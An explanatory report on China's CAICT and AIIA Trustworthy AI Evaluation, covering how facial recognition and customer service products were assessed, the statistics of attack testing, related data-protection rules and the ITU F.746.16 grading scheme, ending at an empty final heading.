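# CAICT's trustworthy AI assessments of facial recognition, customer service and other AI products

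## Who ran the assessments, and how did a product get assessed?

The Trustworthy AI Evaluation (可信AI评测) is a Chinese programme for assessing commercial AI products, including facial recognition software and automated customer service systems. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research and testing institute under the country's industry ministry, opened it to submissions from companies in April 2021. CAICT works with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-sponsored industry body that had published a first assessment of commercial AI systems in 2020. They assess each type of product against its own specification, a written list of requirements and test methods. They announce results in batches, and a product that passes receives a certificate.

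"Trustworthy AI" is one of the more technical parts of the discussion about AI and society. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) that the term has no agreed definition, but that most efforts under that name try to make sure AI systems do what their makers intend. CAICT and AIIA have since moved on to newer products. Their 2026 tests cover platforms for developing large models, AI smartphones and software agents, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI.

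### The institute, the ministry and the alliance

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the cabinet-level department in charge of telecommunications, the internet industry and electronics manufacturing. In its 2021 service guide, *产品服务导册*, CAICT describes itself as a research body directly under MIIT and says it has taken a leading part in helping to draft 17 national and 112 ministerial documents since 2013. It also writes standards, tests equipment and advises companies. It calls itself the only body in China that connects the whole chain from research to certification and industry promotion.

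CAICT's assessment results are not decisions by its parent ministry, MIIT. In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Sheehan (2022) wrote that observers often take CAICT to represent MIIT's views, but that the ministry's leadership had not yet issued its own policy document on trustworthy AI. CAICT was already issuing certificates at that time, in January 2022. Sheehan recommended watching for a ministry document because it would show whether the approach had real bureaucratic weight behind it.

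According to Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a group of institutions set up AIIA in October 2017 under the leadership of four government bodies: MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China. CAICT, in its 2021 guide, lists founding the alliance among its achievements. The two accounts are consistent if CAICT was one of the institutions in the group.

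Luong and Arnold counted 567 named members on AIIA's March 2020 list, of which 511 were companies. But state-owned enterprises and government members together held nearly half of the vice-chair seats, the top tier of membership, and they concluded that the alliance's activities probably follow the central government's priorities where those differ from industry's. Some members made the kinds of product that the assessments would cover. Among the 158 members that worked only on AI, about 7 percent specialised in facial recognition and 8 percent in voice recognition and language processing.

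AIIA also had experience judging companies, having run national competitions whose finalists typically won venture capital, tax benefits and research subsidies. The winner of its 2018 medical AI contest received 500,000 yuan in cash and 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years. For AI chips, AIIA had argued that authoritative third-party platforms, including itself, rather than private companies, should lead standardisation.

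How CAICT and AIIA divided the work of the assessments is clear only in outline. Sheehan describes CAICT as working with the alliance to test and certify AI systems. ChinAI, writing about the later safety tests, credits the partnership with getting companies to take part. The alliance has several hundred member firms, so it is an obvious place to recruit applicants. However, firms submitting products could also belong to the alliance, which helps with the specifications. This overlap is common in industry standard-setting, but it is relevant when judging a certificate used in advertising.

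### From a pledge to a testing programme

AIIA issued a self-discipline pledge for the AI industry in 2019 and its Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Operations in September 2020. Its first published assessment of commercial AI systems also dates from 2020. The assessment was a large step from the pledge, which a company could sign without showing anybody its product.

CAICT called for submissions in April 2021. MacroPolo described this as the institute's first official programme under the "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" name, and said it openly invited Chinese AI companies to submit products. Sheehan expected little of the early rounds because he thought concepts such as explainability were still too hard to define for anything but crude tests. He did expect the tests to improve, and pointed to the effect of shared benchmarks on image recognition, where a public contest had both measured progress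 and driven it.

In July 2021, three months after the call, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the e-commerce company JD, published the reasoning in their *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated it. The preface opens with a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping called for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable, then turns to the G20's 2019 AI principles and to European and American policy. The two organisations argue that the world already agrees on the principles, and that the remaining job is to build them into technologies and products.

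They organise those principles under five characteristics:

- Reliable and controllable: the system works as intended and people can keep it in check.
- Transparent and explainable: people can find out how the system reaches its results.
- Data protection: the developer and operator safeguard the personal and other data that the system uses.
- Clear responsibilities: when something goes wrong, somebody identifiable answers for it.
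- Diversity and tolerance: the system serves different groups of people without treating some of them worse.

Little of this is unique to China. MacroPolo found that the list almost exactly matches a framework the consulting firm Deloitte had published a year earlier, and that it is close to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A few months later, Sheehan was struck by how quickly CAICT was turning the principles into action.

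### What an outside assessor should examine

An assessor cannot measure any of the five characteristics, such as "reliable and controllable", until somebody has broken it down into things to try or documents to read. CAICT and its co-author name six things for third parties to examine. The examples given here with each illustrate the kind of check involved and are not CAICT's recorded methods.

- System security is protection against intruders. An assessor might attack the product's network interface and see whether stored face images or customer records come out.
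- Robustness means that the system goes on working when its input is unusual or hostile. Wang Yuntao of CAICT gave a case in a slide presentation: Wang (2023), in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, cited reports that the company RealAI had unlocked 19 mobile phones with specially made glasses. A test can repeat the trick, with an assessor wearing such glasses in front of a set of phones and counting how many open.
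- Reproducibility means that the same input under the same conditions gives the same result. An assessor can play one set of recorded customer questions to a system twice and compare the answers.
- Data protection is partly a matter for documents. An assessor can ask for the consent form that users saw and the rule for deleting their data, then look in the database for records that should have gone.
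- Traceability means that somebody can reconstruct a past decision. An assessor picks one refused login from last month and asks the developer for the log entry, the version of the model then running and the name of whoever had authority over it.
- Fairness calls for a comparison between groups. If a face-matching system wrongly refuses 2 in 100 genuine users from one group and 6 in 100 from another, the average of the two hides the problem.

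Some of these checks are much easier to carry out than others. Checking reproducibility takes only a fixed set of inputs and time. Robustness testing has no natural end, because a product that resists an attack with one pair of glasses may fail against the next, so a pass depends heavily on which attacks the specification includes. Fairness results depend on who is in the test set, so an assessor with few elderly faces will learn little about how the product works for elderly users. Two specifications could therefore cover all six matters and still differ greatly in how hard they are to pass.

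The six items also match the five characteristics unevenly. Security, robustness and reproducibility all affect whether a system is reliable. Data protection appears in both lists, fairness corresponds to diversity and tolerance, and traceability helps assign responsibility. Explainability has no item of its own, although CAICT names it in the preface as one of three core concerns, along with stability and fairness. A log can record which model refused a customer and when, but not necessarily why. Sheehan's doubts about early testing apply most strongly to explainability, since in 2021 researchers had no settled way to measure it.

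### From application to certificate

The process began with a specification for one type of product, so a face-matching system and a telephone answering system had to meet different requirements. CAICT then invited companies to apply, and they could choose whether to do so. MacroPolo describes the April 2021 launch as a call to submit products. A related CAICT scheme also relied on voluntary applications. *Watching the face watchers* (2022), by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, reported that developers whose apps or software kits used facial recognition could apply to have CAICT check how they handled data.

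Little is documented about what happened after the application. The 2021 guide, CAICT's main public statement about its services at the time, has one line on "trustworthy AI assessment and testing" (可信人工智能评估测试) under the heading "testing and certification". A second line lists grading and comprehensive evaluation of AI systems. The guide gives no application steps, list of materials, fee or period of validity, and its only contact details are the institute's general address, telephone number and email.

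In July 2021, CAICT's guide described its trustworthy AI service as assessment and testing, a more modest term than certification in the stricter sense (认证). The guide does offer certification for data centres, blockchain products, connected vehicles and ultra-high-definition video, among other things. Sheehan and others write in English of "certification" for trustworthy AI too, and successful products did receive a certificate.

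Neither the guide nor Sheehan's two articles specify what a company had to submit. It could have been a finished device, a copy of the software, access to a running service, or a file of documents. The form of the submission affects whether an assessor can check several of the six matters above. For example, an assessor who can only send queries to a running service can test its robustness, but must rely on the developer's account of how it stored the training data.

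It is also unclear who did the testing, and where, beyond the names of the two organisations. The guide does not assign the trustworthy AI work to a particular laboratory. In its pages on digital security, CAICT claims it can run security tests on facial recognition, speech recognition and deepfake products, but it does not connect this to the trustworthy AI programme, so treating the two as one operation would be a guess.

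The review stage, when someone decides whether the test results amount to a pass, is the least documented. None of these documents names the people who decided or gives a general pass mark. They also don't explain whether a company could fix a fault and try again, or what happened to a product that failed. CAICT and AIIA released results publicly in batches, and the first trustworthy AI certificates for facial recognition systems came out in November 2021.

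In 2026 CAICT invited companies to join its first batch of assessments for AI marketing and customer service platforms, and the notice gives some idea of how such a round can work for applicants. It names the standard (T/CCSA 737-2025) and the responsible laboratory, CAICT's CTTL Terminal Labs, and lists the areas under examination, from technical architecture to data security. Companies sign up by scanning a code before a deadline of 30 June 2026. Even this notice gives no fee or period of validity. It also covers a different scheme, run under a standard that two other industry associations developed, so it cannot fill the gaps in the record for 2021.

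### The three-part scheme of September 2022

By 2022, CAICT was describing AI in broader terms than trustworthiness. That April it published its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)*, also available in a CSET translation. The paper describes the field's next stage in terms of technological innovation, engineering practice, and trustworthiness and safety. For trustworthiness and safety, CAICT expected the main work to be applying governance principles throughout an AI system's life cycle.

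Five months later, on 1 September 2022, CAICT's chief engineer Wei Ran announced an evaluation system that also had three parts, covering product capability, application maturity and risk control. He was speaking at a forum on trustworthy AI during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This comes from *How the World AI Conference Shaped the Future of Trustworthy AI*, an account by OPPO Amber Lab, the phone maker's security laboratory, that a third-party website condensed and republished. OPPO was one of the forum's supporting partners. The condensed account is good evidence that Wei made the announcement but weak evidence for the details.

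The three headings suggest a wider scope than the six matters of 2021. In their ordinary sense, product capability means what a system can do, application maturity means how well an organisation has put it to use, and risk control means the safeguards against harm. Most of the 2021 list would fall under risk control. But OPPO Amber Lab only names the headings. It does not define them, give scoring rules or weights, or indicate whether products that had already passed would need a new assessment.

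At the same forum, CAICT's East China branch unveiled a joint laboratory for trustworthy AI with JD's research lab, which had co-written the 2021 white paper. The payments company Ant Group, together with Tsinghua University and CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute, also launched a platform for testing the security of AI systems and opened it to the industry.

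## How were facial recognition systems assessed?

Facial recognition was an easy choice for an early round of assessments because the public was already worried about its security and its use of personal data. Attackers could fool some systems with photographs, masks or, for the 19 phones that Wang cites, specially made glasses. Companies were also collecting face images that could leak, and people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Chinese authorities began to act on the data problem in 2021. On 23 April, the month CAICT opened its programme to submissions, the national committee for information security standards published a draft standard on facial recognition data (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2021). On 27 July, the Supreme People's Court published rules for civil lawsuits over the technology, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Chinese Supreme Court issues interpretation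 enhancing face information protection in civil cases* (2021).

### How a face check works

In the most familiar use, such as logging in to a banking app, a person claims to be a particular customer and the system checks that one claim. Matching the face takes four steps:

1. A camera captures a picture or a short video. Software finds the face and lines it up, so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions.
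2. A neural network turns the face into a long list of numbers, called a template. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar templates.
3. The system compares the new template with the one it stored when the customer enrolled, and calculates a similarity score.
4. If the score is above a threshold that the developer or operator has chosen, the system accepts the match.

A system that searches a database for an unknown person repeats the third step for every record, so it has many more chances to make a false match. Guessing somebody's age or mood from their face is a different task, usually called facial analytics. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, treats it separately in a primer on face recognition for policymakers.

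Matching alone offers little protection against photographs, because a good photograph of the right customer shows the right face and should get a high score. Developers therefore add liveness detection, which checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. It runs on the same camera feed, before or alongside matching, and the user has to pass both checks.

Many apps ask the user to nod, blink or open their mouth, or they flash coloured light at the face and look for the reflection. In *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？*, a report for China's national radio by 马, 于 and 王 (2026), an employee of a large bank said the bank's system may also examine image noise, the consistency of light and shadow, skin texture and three-dimensional depth. These checks run in the background, so the user sees only the request to nod.

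Two error rates describe how well the matching works. The false accept rate is the share of impostors whom the system wrongly accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine users whom it wrongly refuses. Adjusting the match threshold to lower one rate tends to raise the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 impostors and 10,000 genuine users try a system, and that it accepts 50 of the impostors and refuses 20 of the genuine users. Raising the threshold might cut the false accepts to 5 but increase the false rejects to 150. A developer who quotes only one rate therefore tells a buyer very little, because even a system that refuses everybody has a false accept rate of zero.

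Some certificates give both error rates. *FIDO Certified Products*, a public list from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, lists a face verification product from the company iProov with a false accept rate of 0.021 percent and a false reject rate of 0.14 percent. The product therefore accepted about 2 in 10,000 impostors and refused about 14 in 10,000 genuine users. The entry also reports that 0.00 percent of presentation attacks, such as wearing a mask or holding up a picture of the customer, got through. This third figure is needed because the impostors in an ordinary false accept test show their own faces, so a product with a very low false accept rate can still have poor liveness detection.

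The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a long-standing public comparison of face-matching software. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that differences between demographic groups persist in the latest results.

### TFAPP and the first certificates

CAICT also set up a membership group on facial recognition, the Trustworthy Facial Recognition Applications and Protections Plan (TFAPP). Its short Chinese name, 护脸计划, means roughly "face protection plan". Its founding date is uncertain, but it existed by 4 January 2022, when Sheehan listed it among CAICT's initiatives in an article.

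The fullest English description of the group comes from a trade news site, in Biometric Update's *Telpo joins Chinese facial recognition best practices group*. TFAPP's overall aim is to promote the healthy development of the facial recognition industry, and it has four tasks:

- It sets standards based on laws and regulations.
- It carries out testing and evaluation, in order to answer the public's questions.
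- It shares information about safety and trust.
- It holds industry events to spread good practice and encourage companies to regulate themselves.

TFAPP claimed to have 100 members as of 20 January 2022, but this is not a count of tested products. For example, Telpo, a maker of face recognition terminals, announced that it had joined and said the industry urgently needed to deal with leaks of private information, misuse of the technology and discrimination. The article on its announcement mentions no CAICT assessment of a Telpo product.

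Companies were already helping to write rules for facial recognition before this. In November 2019, a working group of 27 companies led by the AI firm SenseTime began developing China's first national standard for applications of the technology, according to Sixth Tone's *27 Companies Drafting China’s First National Facial Recognition Standard* (2019). TFAPP, by contrast, was run by a research institute under a ministry, and its plan included testing from the start or soon after.

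CAICT issued the first batch of trustworthy AI certificates for facial recognition systems in November 2021. Sheehan, who reported it a few weeks later, does not identify the specification or the properties tested, and he gives no grades or pass mark. It is unclear whether CAICT issued the batch as part of TFAPP's testing work or only alongside it.

CAICT's later material does not show what was tested in this batch. Wang's 2023 slides include the white paper's six matters as kinds of test within CAICT's framework, but do not connect them to these products. A certificate from November 2021 might therefore reflect matching accuracy, resistance to masks, data handling, or some mixture. Sheehan thought the value of such certificates would depend on how rigorous the tests were. He wrote that they might speed up research on making algorithms interpretable, or might become "a form of bureaucratic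 rent seeking", in which an official body collects fees or influence without adding much.

Serious attack tests were available in China by April 2021, when the Bank Card Test Center, which assesses payment technology, was offering to test the face recognition algorithms in mobile financial apps. Biometric Update's *Bank Card Test Center launches face biometrics testing for financial services* lists the center's attacks: paper images, still and moving images on a screen, paper masks, computer-made composite videos, three-dimensional masks and model heads. CAICT could have drawn up a similar list for its own specification, but it is unknown whether it did.

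CAICT says in *The biometric security detection of CTTL helps smart terminal companies* that its terminal laboratory has provided face recognition and other testing to dozens of companies. The notice mentions Android 14, a phone operating system released in 2023, so it is poor evidence for what happened two years earlier. It describes the testing as a service for device makers who want to sell abroad and does not mention the Trustworthy AI Evaluation.

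### What a test with no successful attacks can show

The missing details matter because even a perfect score is limited evidence of security, and how limited depends on the number and kind of attacks the assessors tried. For example, if an assessor made 1,000 independent presentation attacks on a face recognition system (a hypothetical figure, not CAICT's) and none succeeded, later attacks of the same kind might still succeed.

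But a system with a small weakness can survive 1,000 attempts by luck. If each attack has a probability *p* of success, the probability that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a result this good would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound. The true success rate may well be lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 3 successes in every 1,000 attempts. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attacks, so an assessor who wanted to bring the bound down to 0.1 percent would need about 3,000 failed attacks.

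The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent, which is hard to arrange. If an assessor holds one mask up to one phone 1,000 times, the result mostly applies to that mask and phone. The assessor would learn more by trying 100 different masks ten times each.

The American laboratory iBeta tested an identity-checking app from the Chinese company Tencent on two phones, a Pixel 4 and an iPhone 13. According to iBeta's *Tencent PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025), the testers used five types of fake and planned 150 attacks with each type on each phone, or 1,500 in all. After every three attacks, a genuine user tried the system to check that it still accepted real people. The app did not classify any of the fakes as live.

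Applying the same formula to all 1,500 attacks gives an upper bound of about 0.2 percent on the average across five types of fake and two phones. For any one type on one phone, there were only 150 attempts, so the bound is about 2 percent. iBeta also measured how often the app refused genuine users, but gave that figure only in its full report, so a reader of the letter alone cannot tell how much the app inconvenienced them in achieving its perfect score.

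However many attempts an assessor makes, a test only measures resistance to the types of attack it includes. A recent court case in Hangzhou involved one that a test with masks and photographs would have missed. Two people used AI to turn photographs of strangers into videos of them nodding and blinking, and used these to get into those strangers' accounts on a shopping platform. They fed the videos to the app in place of the camera's picture, so there was no fake object in front of the camera to detect. Zhang Xiaohan of Fudan University told 马 and colleagues that weaker devices cannot guarantee that the data reaching an app is genuine, and that companies may find it too costly to run their more complex checks on every request. A product could therefore do well in a laboratory, on a secure phone with every check switched on, but worse in ordinary use.

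In an interview with 崔 (2026), *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级*, Wei Jiaqi, an expert at the security company Tianyi, said that tests should cover the newest generative models, unfamiliar methods of forgery and combinations of attacks, as well as known attack samples. He wanted assessors to turn real cases into new tests quickly and to repeat the testing as attacks change. A batch of assessments from November 2021 could not fairly be expected to anticipate the fakes of 2026, but a certificate from that time is weak evidence about the same product's security today.

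### The separate assessment of apps and their data

On 14 March 2022, CAICT opened a voluntary check on how apps handle facial recognition data, which is a separate issue from whether an attacker can fool them. The check covered mobile apps and software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made components that developers build into apps. The next day, Trivium China mentioned user login as one of the uses of facial recognition.

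Wang's slides include an example of the data problem. To collect more data, some face recognition apps photographed the user's whole body without notice, and experts warned people to put their clothes on before using them. Such an app could have excellent liveness detection and still take unnecessary pictures of people without their consent.

Trivium China does not list CAICT's criteria, but the two documents of 2021 show what compliance could have meant at the time. The draft national standard was not mandatory. Its main requirements, as Hunton Privacy Blog summarised them, were these:

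- Organisations should use facial recognition only to identify people, and should not use it to predict things such as their health, work performance or interests.
- They should use it only where other methods are not secure or convenient enough, as at airports.
- They should not use it to identify children under 14.
- They should not store the data without consent.
- They should keep data from China in China.

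The committee took public comments on the draft until 22 June 2021, and a national standard with the same title followed in 2022. Code of China's *GB/T 41819-2022 Information security technology* (2022) gives its scope as all handling of face data, from collection and storage to disclosure and deletion. Resistance to attack falls largely under another national standard, on the technical requirements for remote face recognition systems, which Zhang mentioned alongside it. Data handling and resistance to attack thus have separate standards as well as separate assessments.

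The Supreme People's Court's rules had more force, since judges would apply them from 1 August 2021. CMS explains that a company infringes people's rights if it processes their face data without the consent the law requires, or does not tell them the purpose, method and scope of the processing. It is also liable if it neglects necessary security measures and the data leaks. Consent does not count if the company refuses to serve anyone who withholds it, unless the service needs the face data. It also does not count if the company bundles the request with others. People who suffer a loss can claim compensation, including reasonable legal costs, and a court can order the processing to stop if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Binding regulations specific to facial recognition came in 2025.

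An app developer applying these rules would check whether the login screen asks for consent to facial recognition separately or hides it in a general agreement, and whether users who refuse can still log in with a password. Reporters at *Legal Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, found that some apps still had no clear agreement on facial recognition and had not asked users to consent to it. They also cited a February 2022 media survey in which about 94 percent of respondents used facial recognition often or occasionally. Nearly 40 percent thought misuse had eased since China's new personal information law took effect.

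Other risks are invisible to the user. *Privacy-preserving Computation in Trustworthy Face Recognition*, a survey of the research, covers unauthorised collection, leaks and the reconstruction of faces from stored data. A developer who deletes the photographs but keeps the templates has therefore not removed all the risk. An assessor would need to know what remains in the database and who can access it, which testing the camera with masks would not reveal.

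A facial recognition system that handles data well can still be vulnerable to attack. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported that its researchers had scanned more than 18,000 apps and found about 300 containing facial recognition kits that an attacker could get past with only static photos of the victim.

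## How were customer service systems and other AI applications assessed?

Customer service software is harder to score than facial recognition because a face match is either right or wrong, while an answer to a customer may be accurate but useless, or correct for a different question. Published assessments of customer service systems grade many abilities separately.

### One question, from call to handover

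An intelligent customer service system answers people by text or voice, using speech recognition, language processing and a knowledge base, which is a store of the company's rules and approved answers. Imagine that a customer phones her bank and says, "I did not make the four hundred yuan payment yesterday." A typical system would handle the call roughly like this:

1. It checks who is calling, perhaps by sending a code to her phone.
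2. Speech recognition turns the sound of her voice into text.
3. Language processing works out what she wants, which is to dispute a payment, and picks out the amount and the date.
4. If something is missing, such as which card she means, the system asks. It has to remember what she has already said, which developers call multi-round dialogue. A question about opening hours would need only a single round.
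5. The system finds the bank's rule on disputed payments in the knowledge base, and text-to-speech software reads out the answer.
6. It opens a work order so that somebody investigates the payment. If she is upset, or the system cannot tell what she wants, it passes the call to a human, ideally with a transcript so that she does not have to start again.

An early mistake can make every later step go wrong. Speech recognition is usually measured by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If the software misses one word of the customer's ten-word sentence, the error rate is 10 percent whether that word is "the" or "not". Missing "the" does no harm, but missing "not" makes the system treat her as confirming the payment. An assessor therefore needs to test whole conversations as well as the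 individual parts.

### The missing Chinese specification and an international one

No CAICT or AIIA specification for customer service systems from the early 2020s is readily available, so the test items, levels and pass rules are unknown. The nearest public document is a voluntary standard, or Recommendation, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards. The document, *Technical requirements and evaluation methods of intelligence levels of intelligent customer service* (2022), has the number F.746.16. It grades these systems on their basic functions, core AI technologies, maturity and service experience.

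The Recommendation began in China. ITU's *New work item proposal* (2020) lists MIIT, the Nanjing Research Institute of Next-generation Artificial Intelligence and the technology company Tencent as the sources. According to ITU's *F.AI-ILICSS* (2022), the same three submitted a text for ITU's consent in October 2022. ITU approved the Recommendation on 14 December.

CAICT is not among the three, although MIIT is its parent ministry. ITU names four editors, Xiaofei Dong, Jiaxuan Hu, Pin Wang and Xueqiang Zhang, but does not give their employers. The responsible ITU group's page, ITU's *Artificial intelligence-enabled multimedia applications*, lists Yuntao Wang as rapporteur, the person who leads the group's work. A biography from ITU (2018) describes a CAICT engineer of that name who worked on AI standards and evaluation. This is a looser link, and it does not show that CAICT staff wrote F.746.16,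 because a rapporteur does not necessarily draft each of the group's texts.

It is also unclear whether the Recommendation grew out of a Chinese specification. The proposal dates from June 2020, ten months before CAICT opened the Trustworthy AI Evaluation to companies, so it can't have started as a copy of a specification from that programme unless CAICT had drafted one well in advance. But AIIA was already assessing commercial AI systems in 2020, and the drafters had more than two years to borrow from Chinese work. ITU's public record of the project lists no such source. F.746.16 is therefore best read as a published example of this kind of grading, not as the test CAICT used.

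### What F.746.16 grades

The Recommendation covers robots that phone customers, robots that answer calls and robots that reply by text, as ITU sets out in its scope. It has 27 items under its four headings:

| Part | Items |
|---|---|
| Basic functions (8) | Handling several channels; messages in several media; intelligent dialogue; identity recognition; knowledge base; work orders; collaboration between people and software; abnormal sessions |
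| Core AI technologies (8) | Speech recognition; text to speech; single-round dialogue; multi-round dialogue; knowledge graph; use of several languages; optical character recognition; recommending pictures |
| System maturity (6) | Data visibility; usability; reliability; security; maintainability; auditability |
| Service experience (5) | Access to data; human intervention; calming upset customers; assistance; customer satisfaction |

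A knowledge graph is a database of linked facts, such as which fees apply to which bank card. Optical character recognition reads the text in an image, so a customer could send a photograph of a receipt instead of typing the details.

### How a system might be placed at a level

F.746.16 sorts systems into intelligence levels. A later American standard, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue System Capabilities* (2025), similarly sorts chatbots and other dialogue systems into five levels, from L1 (lowest) to L5 (highest), with a checklist of what a system must do at each. The example below combines the four parts of F.746.16 with a five-level scale. The requirements, scores and rules for combining them are invented and are not F.746.16's own criteria.

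Say that level 3 for multi-round dialogue requires a system to remember a detail for three turns, and level 4 requires it to cope when the customer changes her mind. An assessor runs a set of scripted calls. The bank's system remembers which card the customer named, but when she says that she meant her other card, it continues with the first. It gets level 3 for that item. The assessor goes through the other items in the same way and arrives at a level for each part:

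- Basic functions: 4
- Core AI technologies: 4
- System maturity: 3
- Service experience: 2, because the system is slow to hand frustrated callers to a human

The overall level depends on how the assessor combines these four numbers. If the lowest number sets the overall level, the system is at level 2. A plain average is (4 + 4 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 3.25, which rounds to level 3. If the parts have weights of 30, 40, 20 and 10 percent, the weighted average is 1.2 + 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.6, which rounds to level 4.

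The same product could therefore be rated level 2, 3 or 4 without any change in how it treats callers. A buyer who sees only the overall level can't tell whether strong speech recognition is making up for a poor handover. Such assessments normally use weighting. Under the Internet Society of China's standard *Artificial intelligence—Technical requirements and testing methods for large-scale pre-trained model* (2025), which CAICT helped to draft, assessors weight the tasks by priority and combine the results, for example by a weighted average.

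### Capability, quality and what the list leaves out

Most of the 27 items in ITU's F.746.16 concern what a system can do or how good the service is. Security, reliability and auditability come closest to the six matters in CAICT's white paper. Human intervention also protects customers from being stuck with software that doesn't understand them. But F.746.16 has no heading for fairness, explanation or harm to customers, although CAICT counted explainability and fairness among the core concerns of trustworthy AI.

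Broader headings could still cover some of this. A speech recognition requirement could include regional accents, and support for several languages helps people who don't speak standard Mandarin. But without a separate check, a good overall score can hide poor results for callers with strong accents.

People who answer calls from robots may never have asked for the service, but none of the headings covers whether they agreed to be called or whether the robot tells them it is a machine. Even the item on calming upset customers could serve the company better than the customer, if she ends the call calmer but still without her 400 yuan.

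F.746.16 is meant to grade intelligence, not trustworthiness. A high level would be a reasonable sign that a product is capable, but it would be little evidence of whether the product treats customers fairly.

One CAICT framework addresses risk more directly. Efficient Ops reported in *Inside China Merchants Bank's AI Model Risk Governance* that the bank's customer service model for matching questions by meaning passed an assessment of how mature its risk governance was. This type of assessment examines how an organisation manages the risks of its models, so a bank could do well on it even if its software gives mediocre answers. The report is a repost on a third-party website, which makes it weak evidence for the details.

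### Other product types

It is unclear whether CAICT assessed speech recognition, text recognition, knowledge graphs and robotic process automation (software that copies office workers' clicks and typing) as separate products in these years, or what it tested if it did. The first three appear in F.746.16 as parts of a customer service system, but that doesn't show that CAICT assessed them separately.

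There is better documentation for some other product types, though much of it comes from companies that passed:

- AI computing platforms, February 2023: according to the provider Tianyi Cloud, CAICT examined computing resources, the platform and its applications, along with monitoring, security and recovery from failures. This was part of a neighbouring scheme for computing services.
- Large-model appliances, March 2025: these are machines sold with the hardware and software for running large AI models. Tianyi Cloud describes three CAICT assessments, covering the abilities of lightweight appliances in different settings, the functions and performance of appliances for training and running models, and complete computing packages for large models.
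- Education agents, August 2025: TAL, an education company, says its tutoring product passed a CAICT evaluation with a rating of 4+, but the rating alone does not show what CAICT tested.
- Large models for car services: CAICT's terminal laboratory tested general abilities, knowledge of the field, handling of several media, and security and compliance, according to CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform*.

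The laboratory wrote the method for the car-service test, used it to test the product, and issued the certificate. It says the model "performed well", but its announcement gives no scores.

### From customer service robots to large models

Large models changed what assessors had to test. Older customer service systems mostly chose from answers that people had approved, while large models write new ones and can make things up. The Internet Society of China's 2025 standard, which CAICT drafted with 21 other organisations, therefore includes a measure of how many of the individual facts in a long answer are supported by a reliable source.

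It also covers much of what the headings of F.746.16 leave out. Its 13 safety items fall under robustness, stability, transparency, fairness and traceability. One fairness item tests whether a model gives consistent results for people of different ethnicity, religion, region, sex or age. Under transparency, an assessor checks whether the developer discloses basic facts about the model, whether there is an explanation of the algorithm, and whether the model shows its reasoning to users.

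The standard measures safety in much less detail than ability. Assessors score text classification and question answering by the percentage of correct answers. For 11 of the 13 safety items, including everything on fairness and transparency, they record only whether the model supports the feature. The exceptions are the share of attacks that succeed and the reliability of the content. Two models could therefore both get a "yes" for fairness even if one treated elderly users noticeably worse than the other.

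The standard also shows how AIIA's work can feed into wider rules. For the security of a large-model system, it refers to AIIA/PG 0074-2022, an AIIA specification on trustworthiness. So AIIA had written trustworthiness requirements for large models by 2022, the year ITU approved F.746.16 for the older kind of customer service system. In December 2025, ITU approved *Requirements and framework for advanced intelligent customer service system* (2025), which covers systems built with large language models. F.746.16 remains in force.

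The invitation to CAICT's 2026 assessment of AI marketing and customer service platforms lists six areas: technical architecture and service processes, intelligent functions, recommendations and marketing guidance, contact centre functions, interfaces, and data security. Several continue themes from F.746.16. The invited firms include makers of knowledge bases, call centre software and robots that phone customers.

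Marketing is the main addition. CAICT describes these platforms as question-answering tools that have grown into systems that also contact customers and run sales campaigns. In the bank example, such a platform might take the customer's complaint about the missing 400 yuan and then offer her a loan. CAICT tells buyers to consider whether a platform has sound arrangements for human review and security, and it makes data security a separate area. But the six areas do not explicitly cover fairness, explanation, or whether a recommendation is in the customer's interest.

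## Which firms took part, and what did a certificate show?

AIIA's first published results, from 2020, covered 16 AI systems from 11 firms. Even if all 11 firms belonged to the alliance, they would have made up only about 2 percent of its 511 company members. The figures do not give a pass rate, because it is unclear whether they include products that failed.

Less information is available about the later rounds. Sheehan reported the facial recognition certificates of November 2021 but named no recipients, and no list of holders from CAICT or AIIA is readily available. The names of recipients and the number of products are also missing for the customer service batches. It is unclear whether obvious candidates, such as SenseTime and other large vendors, applied.

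Most of the firms that have publicised their CAICT results passed later tests of other products. Tianyi Cloud publicised results for computing services, TAL for a tutoring product, and the workplace app DingTalk for business software. These results do not help to identify the firms in the 2021 facial recognition batch.

Telpo, the terminal maker that joined the TFAPP group, has three credentials that are easy to confuse, and none of them is a pass in a CAICT product test. Besides its TFAPP membership, Telpo said that it complied with the EU's privacy law and that it had received laboratory accreditation in January 2021 from CNAS, China's national accreditation service, Biometric Update reported. The privacy claim is the company's own statement, and the accreditation concerns a laboratory's ability to produce accurate results.

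### What firms and buyers did with the results

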